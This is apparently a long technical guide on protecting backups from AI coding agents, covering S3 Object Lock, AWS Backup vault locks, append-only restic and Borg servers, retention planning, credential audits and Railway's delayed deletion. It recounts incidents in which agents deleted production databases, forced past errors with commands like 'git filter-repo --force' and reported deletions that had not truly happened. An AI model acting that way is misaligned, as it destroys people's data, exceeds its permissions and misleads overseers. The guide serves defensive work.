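Immutable and append-only storage are both older than coding agents. Until 2023, US securities rules required brokers to store electronic records only in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as "write once, read many". The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that brokers may now instead use a system with a full audit trail, if it can recreate any record that somebody changes or deletes.

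Ransomware gave other organizations a reason to use the same kind of storage, because attackers who encrypt a victim's data often try to destroy the backups too. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* recommends blocking every request to change or delete an existing backup, and deciding in advance how long to keep it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Regular backups* has a similar rule at its highest maturity level, where not even backup administrators can change or delete a backup during its retention period.

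The same locks work against an agent that deletes something by mistake, but the usual retention periods don't suit this purpose. Financial records may have to be kept for seven years, while backups for undoing an agent's mistake usually need to be kept for only weeks or a few months. Locking them for too long causes problems of its own.

### How Amazon S3 locks a file

Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called buckets. Its Object Lock feature works only in buckets that have versioning turned on, where uploading a file under an existing name adds a new version and keeps the old one. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, a lock protects only one version of a file, so a client can still upload newer versions under the same name.

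Each locked version has a retain-until date. Most people set a default retention period for the whole bucket, such as 30 days, and S3 adds that to the time of each upload. Deletion becomes possible on that date, but S3 doesn't delete the version automatically, so old versions will pile up unless somebody also adds a clean-up rule.

A client can also specify a lock for a single upload that overrides the bucket's default. An agent that writes its own backup script could therefore upload files with a one-day lock to a bucket meant to lock everything for 30 days. A bucket policy can prevent this by setting minimum and maximum lock periods.

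S3 has two retention modes, and the choice between them matters more than any other setting here:

- In governance mode, a user with the permission `s3:BypassGovernanceRetention` can shorten the lock or delete the version anyway.
- In compliance mode, nobody can do either before the date, including the root user, who owns the whole account.

A legal hold is a separate lock with no end date. It gives little protection from an agent with full rights, because anyone with the `s3:PutObjectLegalHold` permission can remove it. The version is then unprotected unless it also has a retain-until date. Legal holds are more useful after a loss. If the retention period on the last good backup ends in three days and the investigation will take a week, a hold keeps the backup from becoming deletable during the investigation.

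### An agent tries to delete a locked backup

Suppose a company uploads a database backup, `orders.dump`, on December 1 to a bucket with a 30-day default lock in compliance mode. On December 4, an agent with every S3 permission decides the file is clutter.

The agent first deletes the file by name, as the usual command-line tools do. S3 returns "200 OK", the code for success, but it has only added a delete marker, an empty entry that becomes the newest version and hides the older ones. The file disappears from ordinary listings, and the agent will probably report that it has deleted the backup. All the data is still there, and removing the marker restores the file.

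A person who doesn't know about versions could easily believe that report. The PocketOS backups also looked gone even though Railway still had the data.

If the agent lists the hidden versions and tries to delete the December 1 version by its ID, S3 returns error 403, "Access Denied". The table shows what else the agent might try, assuming its login includes the bypass permission.

| Request | Governance mode | Compliance mode |
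|---|---|---|
| Delete the file by name | S3 adds a delete marker and keeps the version | The same |
| Delete the version by its ID | Refused | Refused |
| Delete the version by its ID, with the bypass header | S3 deletes the version | Refused |
| Upload an empty file under the same name | S3 adds a version and keeps the old one | The same |
| Move the retain-until date earlier | Works with the bypass header | Refused |
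| Move the retain-until date later | Works | Works |
| Remove the bucket's default lock | Works, but only for later uploads | The same |

The bypass header is a line in an S3 request that overrides a governance lock if the sender has the bypass permission. An agent on the command line has to add the header deliberately, which gives some protection against a careless command but much less against an agent that reads the error and looks for an option to get past it, as the agent in the opening case did with `git filter-repo --force`. The S3 website adds the header to every deletion by default, so an administrator with the permission can delete a locked version there without choosing to bypass the lock.

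A governance lock is therefore enough only if the agent's login lacks the bypass permission. Logins with full administrator rights have that permission, so compliance mode is the right choice for them. AWS suggests testing retention settings in governance mode first, which is good advice because nobody can correct a mistake in compliance mode.

As the last row of the table shows, if the agent removes the default lock, the December 1 backup stays locked but the December 5 backup is created without a lock. Occasionally checking the newest backup's retain-until date would reveal this.

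Other clouds offer the same modes with different defaults. Storj's *Object Lock* describes governance mode, compliance mode and legal holds in almost the same terms as Amazon's documentation. But on Storj, the account owner and any user with default project access can override governance mode unless someone restricts them. A governance setup copied from Amazon may therefore create a lock that the agent can lift.

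### Locked vaults for databases and disks

AWS Backup is a separate Amazon service that backs up databases, disks and virtual machines into containers called vaults. This command locks a vault:

```sh
aws backup put-backup-vault-lock-configuration \
  --backup-vault-name shop-vault \
  --changeable-for-days 3 \
  --min-retention-days 35 \
  --max-retention-days 90
```

The `--changeable-for-days` line puts the vault in compliance mode. Without it, the command still succeeds but creates a governance lock, which anyone with the right permission can remove at any time.

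With the line, the lock becomes permanent after a grace time of at least three days. Until then, anyone with the permission can change or remove it, including a person correcting a mistake or an agent. The service reports `"Locked": true` during the grace time too, so the way to tell whether the lock is permanent is to check `LockDate`, the time it becomes final.

After that, AWS prevents anyone, including the root user, from deleting a backup in the vault before its retention period ends. A copy in such a vault would probably have survived the `terraform destroy` at DataTalks.Club.

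The minimum and maximum periods in the command make a new backup job fail if its own retention period is outside the range, rather than adjusting that period to fit. A nightly job set to keep backups for 30 days would fail every night in this vault, and the company would have no new backups there. The limits don't apply to backups that were in the vault before the lock.

Backups of Amazon's virtual machines depend on a machine image. Even with a vault lock, a user with permission to disable that image can block restores until somebody enables it again. The data isn't lost, but a person restoring in a hurry might think it was.

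### Append-only servers

A developer can protect backups from deletion without a large cloud, using a second computer and free software. This works as long as the agent can reach the backups only through a program that blocks deletion.

The open-source backup program restic has a companion for this, rest-server. According to restic's *Rest Server*, its `--append-only` option lets clients create backups but not delete or change existing ones:

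```sh
rest-server --path /srv/restic --append-only --private-repos --tls
```

Without the `--path` option, the server stores backups in the system's temporary folder, where they will be lost. `--private-repos` keeps users out of each other's backups, and `--tls` encrypts the connection once the administrator has installed a certificate.

restic's automated tests show what the server accepts in append-only mode. A client can read any file and add new ones, but it gets error 403 if it tries to overwrite or delete a stored file. It can delete lock files, because these mark an operation in progress and have to be removed when the operation finishes. restic added the tests when it fixed a bug that let clients overwrite a repository's configuration file even in append-only mode.

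BorgBackup, another open-source program, has an option with the same name that works differently. In the current stable series, 1.4 (BorgBackup, 2026), a client in append-only mode can still run `borg delete` or `borg prune`, and the command succeeds. Borg records the deletion but leaves the data in place, according to BorgBackup's *Additional Notes*. The client can also run `borg compact`, which normally frees the space, but in this mode it does nothing and gives no error.

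An administrator can undo such a deletion using a log on the server that lists each change and its time. In BorgBackup's example, an intruder gains access at 15:54:00, and the last change before that is number 5, at 15:53:52. The administrator first copies the repository, then removes its index files and every data file numbered 6 or higher. This returns the repository to its state after change 5.

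Routine maintenance can later make the agent's deletions permanent, because an administrator periodically connects in normal mode to prune old backups and compact the repository. *Additional Notes* warns that any write in normal mode has this effect. Its section on compaction suggests that since version 1.2 the data is removed only when somebody runs `borg compact` or connects with an older version, but it would be unwise to rely on the difference. Borg's append-only mode delays deletion until the next clean-up, so somebody has to check for unwanted deletions before each one.

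`borg check --verify-data` finds backups with missing pieces, which can happen if something deleted parts of a backup but left it in the list. It can't be relied on to detect backups that are missing entirely, because a repository without them is still consistent. Comparing the list of backups with the previous month's is a better way to find those. In *questions about append-only mode repository*, Borg's maintainer, Waldmann (2018), saw only two solutions. An administrator can stay in append-only mode forever and keep buying disks, or make sure before each clean-up that the remaining backups are all anyone will need.

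Version 2 of Borg will be simpler to reason about. BorgBackup's *borg serve* describes a `no-delete` permission that makes the server refuse to delete or overwrite data. There is also a `write-only` permission for clients that should not read old backups, which would keep an agent from finding old passwords in them. But BorgBackup's *Borg release series* still listed version 2 as unfit for production in July 2026.

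With either program, the protection applies only to requests that go through the server program. If the agent has an SSH key that opens a shell on the backup machine, it can delete the backups with `rm -rf`. Borg users can prevent this with an entry in the backup machine's `authorized_keys` file that limits the agent's key to running the append-only command. The maintenance key should then be kept on a different computer, because an agent that finds both keys in `~/.ssh` can use either.

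### Who removes old backups

If the client can't delete backups, they accumulate until the disk is full and new backups fail, so somebody else has to delete old ones. In restic, `restic forget` removes backups from the list, and `restic prune` then deletes the data that no remaining backup uses.

Both commands need full rights to read, write and delete, so restic's *Removing backup snapshots* recommends running them from a separate, well-secured computer. They also need the repository's encryption password. In *Rest-server --append-only*, a thread on restic's forum, the administrator of a server for several departments couldn't prune their backups because the departments kept their passwords secret. Whoever prunes can therefore read everything in the backups, so it's worth deciding who will do it before the disk fills up.

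Depending on the retention policy, good backups can disappear even if the administrator is trustworthy and the server never lets the agent delete anything.

Suppose a laptop makes one backup a day, and a weekly job on the administrator's computer runs `restic forget --keep-last 30 --prune`, which normally preserves 30 days of history. One day at noon, an agent empties the project folder and breaks the backup schedule, so the laptop starts making a backup every minute. By 12:30, the newest 30 backups all show an empty folder. The next weekly job keeps only backups of the empty folder and deletes every good one, even though the agent never sent a request to delete a backup.

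| Rule | What is left if the job runs that evening |
|---|---|
| `--keep-last 30` | 30 backups of an empty folder |
| `--keep-daily 30` | One backup of an empty folder, and one good backup from each of the previous 29 days |
| `--keep-within 30d` | Every backup from the last 30 days, good and bad |

The daily rule keeps only the newest backup from each day. In the example, it would lose a good backup from that morning, but a runaway job couldn't push out backups from earlier days. An attacker can still abuse the rule, because a client can give a backup any date. restic's documentation describes an attacker who adds an empty backup to each of the last three weeks, dated slightly later than the real one. A rule that keeps three weekly backups would then keep the three empty ones.

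For append-only repositories, restic recommends `--keep-within`, which would keep the real backups alongside the fakes. NCSC likewise recommends keeping cloud backups for a fixed time rather than keeping a fixed number of them. S3 clean-up rules are also worth checking because they can delete versions based on how many there are, although they can't remove a version while it is locked.

`--keep-within` also has a gap, because it measures back from the newest backup. If the last good backup is 31 days old and a client adds an empty one today, `--keep-within 30d` will remove the good one at the next run. This could happen without an attacker, for example if a backup job fails silently for a month and an agent then restarts it with the wrong folder. An alert when backups stop arriving would catch the failure in time.

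restic's threat model, as quoted in *Is a safe `forget` command possible when the append-only client was compromised?*, advises against ever running `forget` automatically if a compromised computer might be able to write to the repository. That is the safest course against a determined attacker. For accidents it seems stricter than necessary, and people who have to prune by hand often stop doing it. A reasonable compromise is to schedule `forget --dry-run`, which only lists what it would remove, and have a person glance at the list before running the real command.

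### How long to keep backups

The retention period for backups must be longer than it takes to notice a loss and respond to it, or the backup may be gone when somebody needs it. The period should also include the interval between backups, because with daily backups the last good one may already be a day old when the loss happens.

The retention period also has to cover losses that nobody notices right away. A folder of invoice templates that someone opens on the first of each month can be missing for 31 days before anyone notices. If it then takes four days to find the right backup and the person with the password, a daily backup needs at least 36 days of retention. The common 30-day period is slightly too short for anything people use monthly.

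The table shows what happens with daily backups and a retention period of 30 days if nobody notices a loss until day 35.

| Day | What happens | Newest backup that contains the folder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The backup runs at 2 a.m., and the agent deletes the folder at noon | Day 0 |
| 1 | The backup runs without the folder | Day 0 |
| 30 | The day 0 backup reaches the end of its retention period | Day 0, until the next clean-up |
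| 35 | Somebody looks for the folder | None |

On day 35 there are still 30 backups, the oldest from about day 5. All are intact, but none contains the folder. A lock would not have changed this, because it protects a backup only until its retention period ends. With 45 days of retention, the day 0 backup would have lasted until day 45, leaving ten days to respond.

Noticing a deletion sooner has the same effect as keeping backups longer, and costs less. The NCSC recommends alerts for mass deletion requests, for backups that stop and for changes to retention periods, sent by a route that still works if the company's own systems don't. Those alerts would miss an agent that deletes one folder from a laptop. Tracking the number of files in each backup can help, since a sudden fall is easy to spot.

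### How much space it takes

If a company has 200 GB of data and 2% of it changes each day, that makes 4 GB of changes a day, or 120 GB in 30 days. A backup program that stores only what has changed needs 320 GB for the first copy plus those changes. Thirty full copies would take 6,000 GB.

Large cloud providers charge roughly 2 cents per GB per month. At that price, the first method costs $6.40 a month and the second $120. Extending retention from 30 days to 45 with the first method adds 60 GB, or $1.20 a month. Cost is rarely a good reason to keep incremental backups for only a short time.

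restic and Borg get these savings by cutting files into pieces and storing each distinct piece once. S3's versioning doesn't, because every version is a complete file. If the company exports its database each night as a single 200 GB file and uploads that straight to S3, it stores 200 GB a night even though only 2% has changed. Files that somebody has compressed or encrypted before the backup can cause the same problem in restic and Borg, since a small change in the data can alter most of the file.

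The estimate also holds only for an ordinary month. An agent that reformats or re-encodes everything could make the next backup add close to another 200 GB, so the disk needs spare space.

Older backups can be further apart. NCSC describes, for instance, keeping daily backups for a month and monthly ones for a year. In the example, each additional monthly backup adds at most 120 GB, and usually less, because a file that changed every day counts only once. On day 35, a monthly backup from shortly before the loss would have contained the deleted folder, though without its last changes. Monthly backups can't restore a file that somebody created and an agent deleted between two of them.

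### Locks that run out too early

With incremental backups, a lock can expire while later backups still need the locked data, because S3 counts the lock period from the upload. In the example, the company uploads the first 200 GB on day 0 with a 30-day lock. After day 30, an agent with full rights can permanently delete those 200 GB. The 120 GB of newer changes would still be locked, but almost useless without the data they build on.

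The simplest remedy is to start again with a full copy every 30 days and lock every backup for 60 days. Each full copy then stays locked until the last backup that depends on it is 30 days old. Storage holds two full copies and about 58 days of changes at any time, roughly 630 GB. That is twice as much as before, but the locks don't depend on a weekly job running correctly.

Another remedy is to keep extending the locks on data still in use. AWS describes a system that lists the bucket's contents every week, finds the current versions whose remaining lock time is about to fall below a minimum, and extends their locks. This approach uses less space, but it adds a job that can fail unnoticed, and it puts every current version into compliance mode, including files that had no lock before.

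Amazon added a third option, the event hold, in September 2026 (AWS, *Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds*, 2026). An event hold keeps a version locked while the hold is on, and then for a further period the user chose in advance. A bucket can apply an event hold to every upload by default.

This suits backups well. Suppose the further period is 30 days and the mode is compliance. The company keeps the hold on while any backup uses the data, and releases it when none does. If an agent releases every hold in the bucket, it still can't delete anything for 30 days. Shortening the period first doesn't help the agent, because S3 never moves a retain-until date earlier. Removing a legal hold, by contrast, ends that protection at once. The drawback is that the company stores and pays for a version forever if nobody releases its hold.

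### What locks can't do

Locking a backup preserves whatever it contains. If an agent replaces working code with placeholders, that night's backup will keep the placeholders for 30 days. Earlier versions are still available, but someone has to identify the last good one. Locking also doesn't fix a backup that has been failing or incomplete from the start, and only a restore test will reveal that problem.

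An agent can make an encrypted backup useless without deleting it, by deleting the key. restic encrypts everything, and nobody can read the backup without a password. If the only copy of the password is in a file in the developer's home directory, an `rm -rf` there deletes the laptop's data and makes the backup unreadable at the same time. An agent can also make a cloud backup unreadable if the key is in the cloud's key service and the agent's login can delete keys. NCSC suggests printing the master key as text or a QR code and putting it in a safe. A password manager on another device may be more practical for a small team, but no agent can delete a paper copy.

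Closing the account gets around even the strictest lock. AWS says this is the only way to delete a version in compliance mode before its retention period ends. When a customer closes an account that has locked vaults, AWS suspends the account for 90 days and keeps the backups, then deletes them if the customer hasn't reopened it. An agent is unlikely to close an account by accident, and 90 days is long enough for most companies to notice. A backup under a separate account is still a good idea, because the agent's login can't close that account.

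Mistakes in compliance mode can be expensive because nobody can delete the data before the lock expires. If a faulty script uploads the 200 GB every hour for a day, it adds 4,800 GB. At 2 cents per GB per month, storing that costs $96 with a 30-day lock and about $8,000 with a seven-year lock. A client with permission to set retention dates can also push them decades into the future, so the maximum retention period in the bucket policy matters as much as the minimum.

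One AWS customer described such a mistake in *Job retention "Forever" in Compliance vault lock*. The customer meant to keep backups for six days, but one job was set to "forever", and the vault accepted its backup. A maximum retention period on the vault would have made that job fail. One reply explained that neither the customer nor Amazon can change the lock after the grace time, so the customer will presumably pay for that backup for as long as the account exists.

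Locks can also conflict with privacy law. In many situations, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data, but a company can't erase one person's records from a backup that nobody can change. A short retention period limits the conflict, because the data will be gone within weeks. The company also needs a list of the erasures it has made, so it can repeat them if it restores an older backup.

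Some companies encrypt each person's data with a separate key and delete the key on request, which makes the copy in the locked backup unreadable. Whether that counts as erasure is a legal question, and the keys need backups that follow different rules from the rest. For most teams, it is easier to keep personal data out of backups with long locks, and to lock source code backups for longer than customer database backups.

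## Backups the agent cannot reach, and delayed deletion

If an agent has no credentials that can delete a backup, the backup doesn't need a lock. A single forgotten token can let the agent delete it, so the first step is to find out which credentials the agent has.

### Finding the credentials

Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, lists the credentials that agents usually inherit from a developer as an SSH key, a GitHub token, a cloud profile and a token for the package registry npm. A complete list also has to cover some less obvious places:

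- `.env` files, deployment scripts and old commits in every project on the machine
- environment variables, and any keys that the SSH agent holds
- Terraform state files, which can contain database passwords in plain text
- configuration files for MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to outside services (Ganesan cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in such files on public GitHub, 2,117 of them valid)

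These commands give a first list without printing the secrets themselves:

```sh
bash -c 'compgen -e'          # names of environment variables
ssh-add -l                    # keys the SSH agent holds
ls -a ~/.ssh ~/.aws ~/.kube ~/.railway 2>/dev/null
grep -rIliE 'api_?key|token|secret|password' ~/work --exclude-dir=node_modules
```

The commands should run in the same shell as the agent, because a sandbox may hide some files and the harness may add its own credentials. The last command finds many harmless files and misses anything in old commits.

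Leaving a token on the list because it seems well hidden is unwise. In 2025, malicious versions of the build tool Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, and Ganesan notes that they used the AI tools installed there to help search.

The next step is to write down what each credential can delete, including backups, and whether it gives access to other credentials. A login that can read a company's password store can do anything the passwords in it allow. A credential's past use is a poor guide to what it can delete. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes two agents that ran `DROP TABLE` on production systems during ordinary debugging. Both tables were scratch copies that the developers meant to rebuild, so nothing was lost, but the setup would not have stopped the agents from dropping an important table.

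Removing permissions is usually less disruptive than people fear. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a test of 11 agents in which six chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of scenarios, even though a weaker one would have sufficed. Giving an agent a safer login is therefore not enough if it can still use the powerful one.

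Salomon and colleagues consider such a problem fixed only after a re-test. Here, that means creating a throwaway backup and trying to delete it from the agent's shell with each credential on the list.

### What Railway's credentials can delete

Railway offers three kinds of token, plus OAuth, a login flow in which the user authorizes an app. Railway's *Public API* describes what each one gives access to.

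| Credential | What it reaches | What an agent could delete with it |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Every workspace and project the user can access | All of the user's databases and their backups |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Every project in that workspace |
| Project token | One environment in one project | That environment's data, which may be production |
| OAuth grant | The workspaces or projects that the user selects | Depends on whether the grant is for a viewer, a member or an admin |

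Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* lists requests for both creating and deleting backups, so a token made for a nightly backup job can probably also delete the previous night's backup.

OAuth roles may offer better protection. According to Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, the server accepts a destructive change from the dashboard only if the user is an admin. A destructive change made with a member-level grant should therefore fail there, but the post doesn't cover direct API requests, so those need to be tested.

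People are most likely to overlook the login for Railway's command-line tool. Railway tells agents working in a user's terminal to use that tool, and its version 5.6.1 source code requests admin access to workspaces and projects. A developer who once ran `railway login` has probably given the agent a login that can delete production, even if they have never created a token.

According to Railway's *Scopes & User Consent*, users choose which workspaces to share when they approve a login. If production is in its own workspace and the user doesn't select that workspace, the agent should not be able to reach it. Running `railway logout` ends the session on that machine.

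### Four arrangements compared

The figures below are rough estimates for a 200 GB backup. They assume a 100 Mbit/s connection and storage at $0.015 per GB per month, the price in Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*.

| Arrangement | Failure it prevents | Money | Effort | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cloud account | A production login deletes the backups too | $3 a month for each full copy | About a day to set up | Often under an hour or a few hours, inside the same cloud |
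| Server that pulls backups | The machine being backed up holds a login that can delete its backups | A spare computer or a small rented server | Updates, disk space and alerts | About 4.5 hours |
| Offline disks | The agent has logins for every online copy | Two external disks | Somebody swaps them every week | 4.5 hours, plus fetching the disk |
| Deletion that needs a second person | One powerful login deletes the original | Often nothing | A colleague has to be available | None, if the colleague refuses |

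An administrator of the production cloud account has no rights in a separate backup account unless somebody grants them. The backup account should do the copying. On Amazon's database service, RDS, the production account can share a snapshot, and a job in the backup account then copies it. Sharing alone isn't enough, because the production account still owns the shared snapshot and can delete it. The copy also needs an encryption key that belongs to the backup account.

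Single sign-on can undo the protection of keeping backups in a separate account. If one session on a laptop opens both accounts, an agent running on that laptop can open both too. The backup account should have its own login, which nobody uses on a machine where agents run.

Pulling works for a database much as it does for a Git repository. A scheduled script on the backup server can be this short:

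```sh
#!/bin/sh
set -eu
out="/srv/backup/shop-$(date -u +%Y%m%dT%H%MZ).dump"
pg_dump "$SHOP_READONLY_URL" --format=custom --no-owner --file="$out.part"
mv "$out.part" "$out"
```

`$SHOP_READONLY_URL` contains a database login with read-only access to every table. The script gives the file its final name only after the dump finishes. The dated names protect earlier dumps, as they do in the Git backup.

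The backup server can read all the production data, so it needs good protection against theft, and the agent must not be able to log in to it. *Database lost* describes a Railway customer who lost a database and had to restore a copy more than a week old from another host. The customer then wrote a script to dump the database to a local disk every day, and restored from backup when the data disappeared again. A daily local dump works well unless an agent uses the same computer.

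Railway's guide suggests a scheduled job inside the project that dumps the database and uploads the dump to a storage bucket. The guide's example puts the bucket in the same project as the database, but the guide also allows a store outside Railway. The outside store is the better choice, but the job keeps the key to it in the project's settings. An agent with access to the project could probably read that key and delete the dumps, unless the key can only add files. Having a machine outside the project pull the dumps avoids this problem, because the project then doesn't need a key to the store.

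An agent can't delete a backup on an unplugged disk, whatever credentials it has. The disk is exposed while it is plugged in, so it should be connected only to a computer that agents don't use, and a second disk should stay unplugged at that time. The main drawback is that the backup can be out of date. *Offline backups in an online world* (James L, 2019) points out that more frequent backups mean less lost data, but a person has to handle the disk each time. With weekly swaps, a restore can lose a week of work, so offline disks are best as the last of several copies.

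Requiring two people to approve a deletion protects against a mistake that one person would let through. Before the agent ran `terraform destroy` at DataTalks.Club, a colleague might have asked what the state file listed. In Azure Backup's version, called multi-user authorization, a second administrator controls the permission for critical actions such as turning off soft delete.

Railway's check is weaker because it involves only one person. It asks an admin for a second factor, such as a code from a phone, and only if the admin has set one up. Requiring a second person's approval makes no extra copy, so it doesn't help with a failed disk, and a developer who works alone can't use it.

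### Backups that disappear with the original

A cascading deletion removes a resource and everything that belongs to it. According to Railway's *Backups*, deleting a volume still deletes its backups in this way. Abdelwahab describes the last step of a volume deletion as a recursive `zfs destroy`, which also removes any snapshots of the volume.

Deleting a service can also delete the volume attached to it. In *Volume deleted via bad Terraform apply*, davidmreed reports trying to bring an existing Railway service under Terraform's control. Terraform deleted the service and created it again, which deleted the original volume. The user had backups of the database but not of the other files on the volume.

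Other services keep backups apart from the original. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a storage service that puts backups in a separate vault, so users can restore them to a new volume after the original volume is gone.

Amazon RDS normally deletes a database's automated backups along with the database, as it did at DataTalks.Club. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* explains that manual snapshots survive, as do any automated backups the customer has replicated to another region.

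This Terraform configuration breaks the link:

```hcl
resource "aws_db_instance" "shop" {
  # existing settings
  deletion_protection       = true
  delete_automated_backups  = false
  skip_final_snapshot       = false
  final_snapshot_identifier = "shop-final"
}
```

With these settings, AWS refuses to delete the database until somebody turns off its protection. If the database is deleted after that, AWS keeps the automated backups and takes one last snapshot. Terraform reads the backup settings from its state file, so they have no effect until somebody runs `terraform apply`. Restoring an old state file, as the agent did at DataTalks.Club, would bring back the old settings.

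It is best not to rely on one setting to protect backups. A user on the forum of HashiCorp, Terraform's maker, reports setting `delete_automated_backups` to false and still losing the automated backups when Terraform replaced a database (*delete_automated_backups = false Not Preventing Backup Deletion During RDS Instance Replacement*).

AWS keeps a database's manual snapshots when the database is deleted, but `terraform destroy` deletes the snapshots too if they are in the same Terraform state. Backups therefore need a separate state file and login, or need to be managed outside Terraform. Alexey Grigorev keeps his backups outside Terraform and also stores copies in S3 with versioning turned on.

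A backup that is kept after its database is deleted can still be deleted itself. RDS keeps retained backups only for the database's usual retention period, and AWS documents a single command, `delete-db-instance-automated-backup`, that deletes them sooner. An agent cleaning up after a deletion may well run it.

### Deletion protection is a delay

Deletion protection makes a service refuse to delete a resource while a setting is on. On RDS, it takes one extra command to get past it:

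```sh
aws rds modify-db-instance --db-instance-identifier shop \
  --no-deletion-protection --apply-immediately
```

AWS says that turning off deletion protection causes no outage, so nobody using the database would notice. In Terraform, the agent would change `true` to `false` and apply the configuration. Grigorev turned the protection on in both AWS and Terraform after his loss. He accepts that anyone can remove it from the command line, but values the extra step it adds before deletion.

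That refusal helps when an agent has picked the wrong database, because it gives the agent a reason to check. It helps much less when the agent treats errors as obstacles. The protection is also often off where agents work. AWS turns it on by default for databases that people create on its website, while Terraform leaves it off by default, according to OpenFabr's copy of its documentation.

Denying the agent's role permission to delete databases protects them better than a deletion protection setting does, as long as the agent can't edit its own permissions. The role can still allow it to modify databases. An alert when someone turns deletion protection off is also useful, because that rarely happens by accident.

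### How Railway delays a deletion

Railway's soft delete schedules the volume for deletion 48 hours later and emails the workspace's admins. If nobody cancels by then, the server destroys the data on disk.

In the code that Abdelwahab published, the server deletes a volume immediately unless the request asks for a delay and names a user and a change. The API's `volumeDelete` request used to delete volumes immediately. Railway extended the delay to those requests after the PocketOS deletion, and its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced this on May 1.

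Customers seem unable to bypass the wait. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, alfer-svg (August 2026) described trying to remove an unwanted volume through the API, the command-line tool and the dashboard. Each reported success, but the volume stayed on the list. Railway's automated support replied that the volume was in its 48-hour waiting period, which even staff could not shorten.

Some soft-delete systems let people cut the recovery period short, so it is important to check who can do so. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a 30-day trash that users can empty immediately. With NetApp's *volume recovery-queue commands*, an administrator can change how long a deleted volume stays recoverable. An agent with the right login could do either.

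Delayed deletion can also block new deployments. One Railway user couldn't redeploy a service because the deleted volume still counted toward the account's limits, according to *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*.

### What 48 hours miss

The delay applies to some of the ways to lose data at Railway, but not to all of them.

| Action | Is there a 48-hour wait? |
|---|---|
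| Deleting a volume, by any route | Yes |
| Deleting a project in the dashboard | Yes |
| Deleting a project with the command-line tool | Safest to assume not |
| Wiping a volume | No |
| Dropping tables or emptying them | No |

The sources disagree about how Railway's command-line tool deletes projects. In *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, whoszsubham (2026) asked for help on June 18, 2026, after deleting a live project while clearing out empty duplicates. Railway replied that deletions through the tool or the API are immediate and permanent. This was out of date for volumes, but Railway's documentation for the `railway delete` command also calls project deletion permanent. The source code for version 5.7.0 of the tool, however, describes project deletion as scheduled. The command's `--yes` option skips the confirmation, and an agent may add it routinely.

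Wiping a volume erases its contents but leaves the volume in place. *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) reports that a customer who had replaced a volume in May was told that the emailed link would restore a deleted volume, but that there was "no path forward" for a wiped one.

The delay also doesn't cover commands run inside a database. In September, pernorrgren reported in *Volume data loss* that every core table was suddenly empty. The volume was healthy, so Railway had no deletion to cancel and said it couldn't recover the data. An agent with a database password can cause this kind of loss without a Railway login.

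The delay also helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour delay means the data is gone at 6 p.m. on Sunday, 15 hours before people return to work. The law firm DAC Beachcroft, summarizing the NCSC's guidance, notes that soft delete needs regular monitoring for this reason. Microsoft says Azure Backup keeps deleted backups for another 14 days, which gives people more time to notice.

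People also need to know how to cancel a delayed deletion. In July, a team noticed within the 48 hours that it had deleted the wrong volume and tried to reattach it to a service. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) records that the volume stayed unreadable and the team lost its development data. Railway later explained that the way to restore a volume is through the link it emails to the workspace's admins, so a mailbox that nobody reads at weekends is a bad address for an admin account.

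### A provider's hidden copy is not a plan

The founder of PocketOS announced on April 27, three days after the deletion, that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). Other Railway customers had a different experience.

On April 13, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer trying to fix a conflict between two volumes used the same `volumeDelete` request and deleted the wrong one, which contained the production database. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked whether Railway had any snapshot or backup. An employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions through the dashboard. The customer didn't reply, and the forum software later marked the thread as solved. A second thread, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (antjanlaban,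 2026), received no answer before the customer closed it.

Abdelwahab wrote two weeks later that Railway keeps disaster backups for every customer. If that is true, Railway should have had a copy of this customer's volume too, but the employee didn't mention one. Nobody in the threads explains the difference. The copy may have been missing or too old, or the employee may not have known about it. PocketOS also had a widely read post and the attention of Railway's chief executive, which most customers can't count on.

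In early May, a children's science education business lost its bookings, customer list and financial records when somebody or something ran `DROP SCHEMA CASCADE`, which deletes a whole group of tables. docrocket-mad cited Abdelwahab's post in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* and asked for the same check of the disaster backups. The reply pinned as the solution called the two cases "very different scenarios". PocketOS had lost a volume, which Railway's safeguards covered. The education business's volume was intact, and its database had carried out a valid command.

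The distinction is reasonable as a limit on what Railway supports, but a copy of the volume from the night before would presumably have contained the tables. The customer accepted the explanation and closed the thread while still trying to rebuild the data from the database's own files. In the closing message, the customer said that Railway's post had arguably given the impression that it protects against more than it does.

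In June, whoszsubham also got the same answer despite the post. Staff said no backups had been set up and recovery was unlikely, but they asked the storage team whether the data was still physically on a disk. The thread closed without anyone posting a result.

AWS is more open about its hidden copies. Its documentation tells customers who have deleted a database by mistake to contact support immediately, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days". Grigorev may have got his snapshot back this way. But a customer can't test such a copy beforehand or find out how old it is.

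A nightly dump outside Railway would have let PocketOS and the other two database customers restore their databases that same day, losing at most a day's data. Storing 30 days of 20 GB nightly dumps costs $9 a month.

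## Recovering after a deletion and testing that recovery works

A copy that survives the deletion can still be lost afterwards, because the agent may still be running or a scheduled clean-up may remove the last good backup. The safest order is to stop every process that writes or deletes data, copy what is left, revoke the agent's credentials, and then search for the missing data, starting with the nearest copy.

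### Stop, copy and revoke

Recovery starts with interrupting the agent, then looking for subagents and commands it left running in the background. The next step is to pause file syncing and any job that deletes old backups. If a live database has lost data, taking the site offline as well avoids having to merge new orders into the restored ones later.

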